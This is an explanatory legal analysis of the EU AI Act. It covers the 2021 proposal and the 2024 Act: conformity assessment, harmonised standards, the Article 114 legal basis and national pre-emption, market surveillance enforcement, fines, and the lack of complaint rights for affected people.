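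No outsider took part in the internal control procedure. Article 43 let only providers of biometric systems choose between internal control and an outside assessment, although Mökander and colleagues write that providers of all stand-alone systems had that choice. The software firm could have hired an auditor privately, but it would still have had to follow the internal procedure.

If the program passes, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, stating that the program complies and that the firm takes sole responsibility for the declaration. It then puts the CE mark on the program or, if that isn't possible, on the packaging or accompanying documents. The firm must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years.

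Before selling the program, the firm registers it in a public EU database. The entry gives the firm's name, the program's purpose, the countries where it is on sale, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. It does not include the training data, the test results or the names of customers. A rejected applicant could therefore have discovered that the program existed, but not whether the supermarket had used it on her. The 2024 Act requires users of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

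The firm can now sell the program throughout the EU. It must keep collecting data on the program's performance, partly from its customers, and report serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights law to the authorities.

The supermarket would have had to follow the instructions and monitor the program. The proposal did not separately require it to give anyone the time or authority to overrule a ranking. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a provider willing to take risks could write undemanding instructions, and the user would not be liable for following them. An earlier draft, leaked before publication, had required users to let staff reject the system's output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission dropped this requirement and let users organise oversight as they saw fit. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 400 applications would probably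 have accepted the ranking. The 2024 Act requires users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Face identification and medical devices

A company selling face identification software could have chosen between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it fully applied harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The company would have had to follow the stricter procedure, assessment by a notified body, if it applied the standards only in part, or if none existed and the Commission had not issued its own specifications.

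A notified body is usually a private certification firm, and the provider may choose which one to use. Under Annex VII, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training and testing data. It can run its own tests, visit the developer's premises and, where necessary, demand the source code. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body carries out periodic audits during that time.

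For systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public body takes the notified body's place. This would often be the data protection authority. The software must also be designed so that two people confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

An AI medical device, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, would have gone through the existing procedure for medical devices. The notified body that already checks the device would also have checked it against the AI requirements, provided that body had shown it was competent to do so. The manufacturer would have prepared one set of technical documentation and one declaration covering both laws. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they apply all the relevant harmonised standards. Under the proposal, they could have done so only if they also applied standards or Commission specifications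 covering the AI requirements.

These procedures had a few exceptions. Banks' credit-scoring systems would have been assessed as part of ordinary banking supervision. A national authority could also allow a system onto its market before the assessment was finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives, if the authority itself concluded that the system met the requirements.

### When a system changes

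A system needed a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which meant a change that might affect its compliance or a change in its intended purpose. If the software firm adapted its CV program to decide which existing employees to dismiss, it would have had to assess the program again.

The proposal had a special rule for systems that keep learning after sale, since otherwise each update might have triggered a new assessment. Changes did not count as substantial modifications if the provider had determined them in advance, described them in the technical documentation and covered them in the original assessment. The provider also had to guard against feedback loops, such as a CV-screening program learning from recent hires that its own earlier rankings may have influenced.

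The rule gave providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A notified body could have rejected an overly broad description, but under internal control providers themselves judged whether their descriptions were precise enough.

### Private standards and self-assessment

The proposal never mentions CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call them arguably its most important actors. The Commission was expected to ask them to write the harmonised standards for AI. Providers could ignore the standards and interpret the legal requirements themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer, and Article 9 required providers to take account of the state of the art as reflected in the standards anyway. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the real rule-making would probably happen in the drafting of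 these standards.

Who writes the standards matters more for AI than for most products. Standards for toys already involve judgements about acceptable danger, but a committee writing a standard for hiring software might have to decide how much more often a program may wrongly reject women than men. Consumer groups struggle to afford a place on standards committees, and most groups that represent people affected by AI have no experience of working on them. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. A standard usually costs a few hundred euros to read, because national standards bodies own the copyright.

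The Commission kept some control, since it could write "common specifications" if standards were missing or inadequate, or if it saw a specific concern about fundamental rights. Providers that did not follow these specifications would have had to show that their own solutions were at least equivalent. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no sign that the Commission wanted to use this power.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubt whether the arrangement is lawful. A doctrine dating from the Court of Justice's *Meroni* judgments of 1958 limits how far EU institutions may delegate their powers to outside bodies. The Commission maintains that harmonised standards are voluntary, which makes them look less like delegated rules. But in *Fra.bo* (2012) the Court was willing to review a private standards body's activities because of their effect on trade, and in *James Elliott Construction*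 (2016) it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The more the Court treats standards as rules, the more the Commission appears to have handed its rule-making power to private organisations. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that the proposal "might plant a constitutional bomb" under the whole product safety system, because it asks these organisations to make decisions about fundamental rights. They were predicting how the Court might rule, and no judgment had yet found the use of harmonised standards to be an unlawful delegation.

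Self-assessment drew just as much criticism. The proposal had pages of rules on notified bodies but gave them little to do. Under the AI rules themselves, only remote biometric identification systems might have needed one, and even those would not need one once the provider could fully apply harmonised standards. The Commission hoped to have standards ready before the law applied, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that such bodies might never be required.

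The Commission defended self-assessment in the memorandum published with the proposal, on the grounds that the AI sector was very innovative and that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Professional certifiers knew more about product safety than about the risks of hiring or welfare software. Article 43(6) allowed the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, after considering how well self-assessment was working and whether notified bodies had enough capacity.

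The proposal did little to end the shortage of AI auditors. Certification firms have no reason to hire them if the law gives the firms no customers, so the Commission might have waited a long time for the capacity it wanted. It would also have had less evidence about whether internal control worked, because notified bodies normally pass on what they learn to regulators.

Mökander and colleagues observe that external auditors often lack access to a company's internal processes and have little influence on design, whereas internal auditors can catch problems while developers can still fix them. But internal auditors may go easy on their employer. Annex VII would have given notified bodies much of the access that external auditors often lack, though the provider would still have chosen its own assessor. Mökander and colleagues considered assessment before sale combined with monitoring afterwards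 a robust basis for enforcement, but they wanted stronger safeguards around internal checks.

### The dispute over costs

The Commission's estimates for compliance and verification totaled €9,000 to €14,500 for an average high-risk system. The Commission also expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At that rate, a single user would spend about as much on oversight in two years as the provider spent on compliance and verification.

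The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published a far higher estimate in July 2021. It put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, and calculated that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, mostly to set up and run a quality management system. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that the Center had misused their data to reach its total. The Center had applied the cost of compliance to all spending on AI, although the requirements covered only high-risk systems, and had assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work.

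CEPS was defending its own study, but its first objection follows from the text. The €31 billion is closer to the cost of option 4, the rejected plan to regulate every AI system. The figure for small firms is harder to dismiss. A start-up with no quality management system would have had to create one, and the memorandum included no separate estimate of that cost. The proposal's only provision on this was that the system should be proportionate to the size of the organisation.

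### Exemptions and delays

The 2024 Act kept internal control for most Annex III systems, but a listed use no longer automatically makes a system high-risk. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but a listed system that profiles people, such as one that profiles job applicants to rank them, is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. Companies therefore have some power to judge their own risk level, which Access Now had warned about in 2020.

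In 2021 the Commission expected the standards to appear in 2024 or 2025. It later asked CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the late standards and member states' slow progress in setting up the necessary authorities. The first reason supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's view that the standards were voluntary more in law than in practice. If companies could easily have worked from the legal requirements alone, missing standards would have been a much weaker reason to postpone the law.

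## What was the legal basis, and what did it mean for national law and enforcement?

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to regulate technology or protect fundamental rights. The Commission therefore based almost all of the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, in which goods and services can move freely between member states.

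The European Commission argued that some member states were already considering their own AI rules. If each wrote different rules, a company selling the same software across the EU might have to satisfy 27 sets of requirements and would often be unsure which applied. The Commission argued that a single law would remove those barriers and protect people equally in every member state.

The memorandum did not name any national law that had already obstructed trade. Article 114 does not require an existing obstacle, because the EU may also act to prevent likely future ones. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because the predecessor of Article 114 gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. The AI proposal had a stronger legal basis, since software crosses borders easily and most of the requirements concerned the product itself.

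Article 114 fits less well where there is hardly a market. Cserne, Ducato and Živković, legal scholars at the University of Aberdeen, point out in *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"* that many high-risk uses, such as those in law enforcement, take place outside any market. They warn that the language of market integration could obscure the aim of protecting rights. The proposal also covered systems that an authority built for itself, though the Commission could reply that police forces buy software too.

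EU lawmakers have since used Article 114 for purposes even further from trade. Article 114 is the only legal basis for the 2026 amendment that bans nudification apps, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026).

### Police cameras in Ireland and Denmark

The ban on live biometric identification by the police had a different basis, Article 16 of the same treaty, which lets the EU make rules on data protection. The Commission chose it because the ban limits how the police process personal data.

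This choice mattered for Ireland and Denmark, whose opt-outs from EU cooperation in policing and criminal justice extend to data protection rules for that field. The ban would not have bound Denmark at all, and it would have bound Ireland only where Ireland had joined the police or judicial cooperation concerned. Danish police could therefore have scanned a shopping street for pickpockets without breaching the ban, although Danish law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still have limited them.

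The opt-outs did not cover the rest of the proposal. Live face recognition was also a high-risk use, and the requirements for high-risk systems rested on Article 114, which binds both countries. A company selling such software to the Copenhagen police would still have needed a conformity assessment. The 2024 Act keeps both opt-outs and extends them to police use of the crime prediction and biometric categorisation that it bans.

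### Could a country still go further?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried most about what Article 114 might take away from national parliaments. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Once the EU harmonises a field under Article 114, member states can legislate there only as far as the EU has left them room. Under *maximum harmonisation* it leaves none. National courts must set aside stricter rules, and every country must admit products that comply with the EU law.
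2. The field was huge. Article 1 announced harmonised rules for the marketing and use of AI systems, and the broad definition of an AI system took in a great deal of ordinary software.
3. The duties covered only a small part of that field, mainly the high-risk systems.
4. In recital 1, the Commission wrote that the law would stop member states from restricting AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".
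5. Member states might therefore be unable to regulate systems for which the EU itself had set no requirements.

If the proposal harmonised areas in which it imposes nothing, it would be unusual among EU product laws. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems, which face detailed rules, and all others, which face almost none. They accept that uniform rules make sense for high-risk systems because the requirements are complex. But they think the proposal might have done more to deregulate other AI systems than to regulate them.

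The argument is strongest for rules on marketing. Suppose Austria wanted every AI developer to limit the carbon footprint of its products, or to make them accessible to blind people. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that Austria would have needed the Commission's approval under one of the narrow exceptions in Article 114. One exception allows new environmental rules, but only if they are based on scientific evidence and address a problem specific to that country. Austria would struggle to meet the second condition because climate change is not specific to Austria.

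Rules on use are harder to assess because there was little precedent. Earlier laws under the New Legislative Framework put no duties on people who used a product after it was installed. The closest comparison is the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *Philip Morris* (C-547/14). An EU directive had harmonised parts of the rules on tobacco packaging and let member states add requirements such as plain packs. Tobacco companies argued that a law based on Article 114 could not let member states go further in a field it had harmonised. The Court avoided the problem by holding that the directive harmonised only certain aspects of packaging, which left member states free to regulate the others.

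A court could have read the AI proposal in the same way. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the text of the tobacco directive gave the judges several grounds for their reading. The directive's stated scope was "certain aspects" of labelling and packaging, it referred repeatedly to aspects it did not regulate, and a clause let countries go further. The AI proposal had no equivalent for its scope as a whole.

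Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also rule out reading the proposal as a minimum standard that countries could exceed, because in their view the Court does not allow such minimum standards under Article 114. This is too categorical, since the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, which rests on the predecessor of Article 114, expressly lets countries protect consumers more strictly. They cite a specialist themselves, Stephen Weatherill, who calls the case law on minimum harmonisation "a mess". But unlike the 1993 directive, recital 1 of the AI proposal suggested that countries could not set stricter rules.

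Two other passages seemed to leave countries more freedom, within limits. In its memorandum, the European Commission wrote that the proposal left room for national action that did not undermine the proposal's objectives. The Commission's examples were the internal organisation of market surveillance and measures to foster innovation, neither of which would let a country protect people more strictly. Article 29(2) preserved users' other obligations under national law, but only for users of high-risk systems. A country would have had a clearer right to add duties for an employer using a high-risk hiring tool than for a shop using a program not listed as high-risk.

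The weakest step in the argument is its reliance on recital 1. A recital cannot create a prohibition that the articles do not contain, and no article expressly barred national rules on unregulated systems. The Court might well have limited harmonisation to the matters that the proposal regulated. But a government could not have known in advance how the Court would rule, and any company that disliked a national rule could have cited recital 1 to challenge it in court.

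Even a ruling for the member states would not have ended the litigation. Companies can also use the treaty rules on free movement to challenge national limits on how people use a product, if those limits seriously impede market access. In 2009 the Court applied this reasoning to Swedish restrictions on jet skis. A country can defend such a limit as a proportionate way to protect a public interest. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledge that the risk of these challenges exists with or without an AI law.

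### The French law on public algorithms

France's 2016 *Loi pour une République numérique* is an example of the national rules at stake. It requires public bodies to tell people when they have used an algorithm to reach a decision about them. On request, the bodies must also explain which data the algorithm used and how it weighted them.

If a French town used a statistical program to decide who gets an allotment garden, the program would have met the proposal's definition of an AI system. Annex III did not list this use, so the proposal put no duty on the town, but French law would still require the town to explain its decision.

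If the proposal fully harmonised the use of AI, the French rule would be a national restriction that the Regulation did not authorise, and a court might have to set it aside. The rule doesn't forbid the program, but a vendor that won't disclose its formula cannot sell to French towns, and the Commission wanted to remove such barriers. Article 29(2) would not protect the rule, because the program is not high-risk.

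Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also consider a narrower reading, in which the proposal harmonised only transparency rules and left everything else to the member states. Many national laws would then remain valid, though perhaps not those about transparency.

France's best reply would have been that its law regulates administrative decisions, not AI. The law applies even to algorithms too simple to count as AI, and how a town explains its decisions to residents has little to do with trade. That seems the better argument. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius claim only that the legal position was uncertain, and they were right about the 2021 text.

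### What the 2024 Act clarified

The 2024 Act explicitly protects several kinds of national rule. Under Article 2(11), member states may keep or introduce laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and may allow collective agreements that do the same. National labour law and consumers' existing remedies also remain unaffected, according to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Member states may also restrict remote biometric identification more tightly than the EU does. Article 50(6) preserves other national transparency duties for organisations that use AI systems, which gives the French law support in the text that it lacked in 2021.

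Recital 1 still contains the sentence barring national restrictions that the Regulation does not authorise. The new permissions may strengthen that sentence, since a company can now argue that lawmakers listed all the exceptions they wanted. Outside those exceptions, a country that wants to limit the marketing of an unlisted AI product is in much the same position as before.

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, largely confirms the early diagnosis. It argues that the Act occupies almost the whole policy space for AI but puts duties on only a fraction of systems, so it deregulates far more than it regulates. The article treats preventing fragmented national rules as the Act's true purpose and calls for a more honest debate about that purpose, without attacking harmonisation itself.

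The 2026 amendment also favours consistent enforcement. Under recital 4 of the Council of the European Union's text, authorities should avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement when they apply sectoral and national laws. This assumes that some national laws will survive, but it gives little encouragement to a country that wants to be stricter than its neighbours.

### Who would have enforced the rules

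National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, would have done most of the enforcement. The proposal did not require countries to create new authorities. Existing product regulators would have handled AI in machinery or medical devices, and financial supervisors AI in banks. For systems used by the police and by immigration and asylum authorities, each country would have chosen either its data protection authority or the body that already supervised those services.

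Article 64 would have given these authorities strong formal powers, including full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data. They could also demand the source code where they needed it to assess a high-risk system. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could obtain the documentation for Annex III systems. If that was insufficient, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

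Suppose the Belgian authority suspected that the CV-screening program was rejecting mothers. It would have evaluated the program and, if it found a breach, ordered the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the provider did too little, the authority could have restricted the program in Belgium and notified the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objected within three months, every country would have had to take appropriate measures too. If there was an objection, the Commission would have decided within nine months of the notification whether the Belgian measure was justified.

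Article 67 went further and let an authority act against a system that complied with the law but still endangered health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It did not mention high-risk systems, so it could arguably have covered unlisted systems too. This softens the "cliff edge" a little, because a country that could not pass a general rule on companion chatbots might still have removed a particular dangerous one, subject to the Commission's review.

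The proposal required users who found a serious incident or malfunction in a high-risk system to stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor. The provider had to report the problem to the authorities as soon as it established a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the problem. Serious incidents included deaths and major damage to property.

This chain of reports works better for accidents than for discrimination. If a hospital's software gives a patient the wrong dose, somebody will probably notice. A hiring program that gives mothers lower scores appears to work normally, so the supermarket would discover the pattern only if it looked. The applicants have the strongest reason to look, but the proposal gave them no role in the reporting.

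The maximum fines were high, and the 2024 Act changed them:

| Breach | Proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Data requirements for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

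The percentages refer to a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. Under the proposal, the higher of the two limits applied, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risked a fine of up to €600 million for a banned practice. The 2024 Act applies the lower limit to small and medium-sized firms. The proposal let each member state decide whether to fine its own public bodies, although police forces and welfare offices would have used many of the most sensitive systems.

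The European Commission estimated that supervision would require between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each country already had, or at most 675 people across the EU. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the estimate "dangerously optimistic" and point out that the larger data protection authorities alone have hundreds of employees. The supervisory authorities would have had to look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks, assess manipulative practices and scrutinise automated welfare systems, work very different from testing products such as toys.

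They also note that market surveillance authorities, unlike data protection authorities, need not be independent of the government. Article 59 did require countries to safeguard these authorities' objectivity and impartiality, and to provide staff who understood both AI and fundamental rights. But a ministry investigating another ministry's fraud-detection software might still hesitate to embarrass it. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue more broadly that the adopted Act's combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between those two legal traditions.

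EU countries have been slow to name the two national authorities that the 2024 Act requires. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 had named both by early 2025, and that 14 had named neither by the relevant deadline. In Germany, a planned body for sensitive uses such as law enforcement and border control is designed to be independent, according to the Institut für Europäische Politik's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026). However, the German states, which run most of the country's police, will supervise AI in their own authorities.

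### The missing right to complain

The AI proposal gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain to a regulator, or to go to court if the regulator did nothing. The GDPR gives both rights to anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data. The proposal also created no right to sue a provider or user for breaking its rules, and consumer groups could not bring complaints on people's behalf.

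Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius object to the proposal's lack of a right to complain, mainly because complaints hold regulators to account. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook to the Irish data protection authority, which declined to investigate. His challenge led the Court of Justice to strike down the EU's main data-transfer arrangement with the United States in 2015. Under the AI proposal, only companies and others with duties under it could have challenged a regulator's decision, so an applicant rejected by a program could not have contested a decision to leave it on sale.

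General EU product law did require authorities to have procedures for following up complaints, so an authority might have read a letter from the applicant. But it could treat the letter as one source of information among many, and it did not owe her a decision. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest borrowing from the EU's timber rules, under which authorities should try to check a company when outsiders raise "substantiated concerns".

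Others put more weight on the rights themselves. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called the absence of the affected individual from the proposal a "blind spot". Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, and her co-authors argued in August 2021 that the proposal failed to give fundamental rights their special legal weight. They wanted it to include individual rights and a complaints mechanism. In a 2021 Jotwell review of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's paper, Margot Kaminski found the lack of individual rights "more shocking" than they did. She also asked whether other EU laws might fill the gap.

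The European Commission claimed in its memorandum that affected people would have effective redress, because AI systems would be transparent and traceable and authorities would have strong powers once the systems were sold. Other laws would have given those people the right to sue. The rejected mother could have brought a sex discrimination case, in which the employer would have had to disprove discrimination once she showed facts suggesting it. The program's logs and test results might have contained those facts.

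But the proposal gave that evidence to the authorities and not to her. An equality body could have requested the documentation if she had persuaded it to take an interest. Before that, she would have had to do the hardest part of her case on her own, which was finding out that the supermarket had used the program.

The 2024 Act fills part of this gap. Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, a route that *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) describes as fairly open. Article 86, which covers most Annex III systems, applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has a right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main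 elements of the decision. Consumer groups can also bring collective actions over breaches.

The right to complain remains weaker than under the GDPR. Authorities must take complaints into account, but the Act gives complainants no right to a decision and no specific remedy in court if the authority does nothing. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competing European Values Under the Spotlight of the AI Act* (2024) criticises the lack of judicial remedies for infringements. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue for damage caused by AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.
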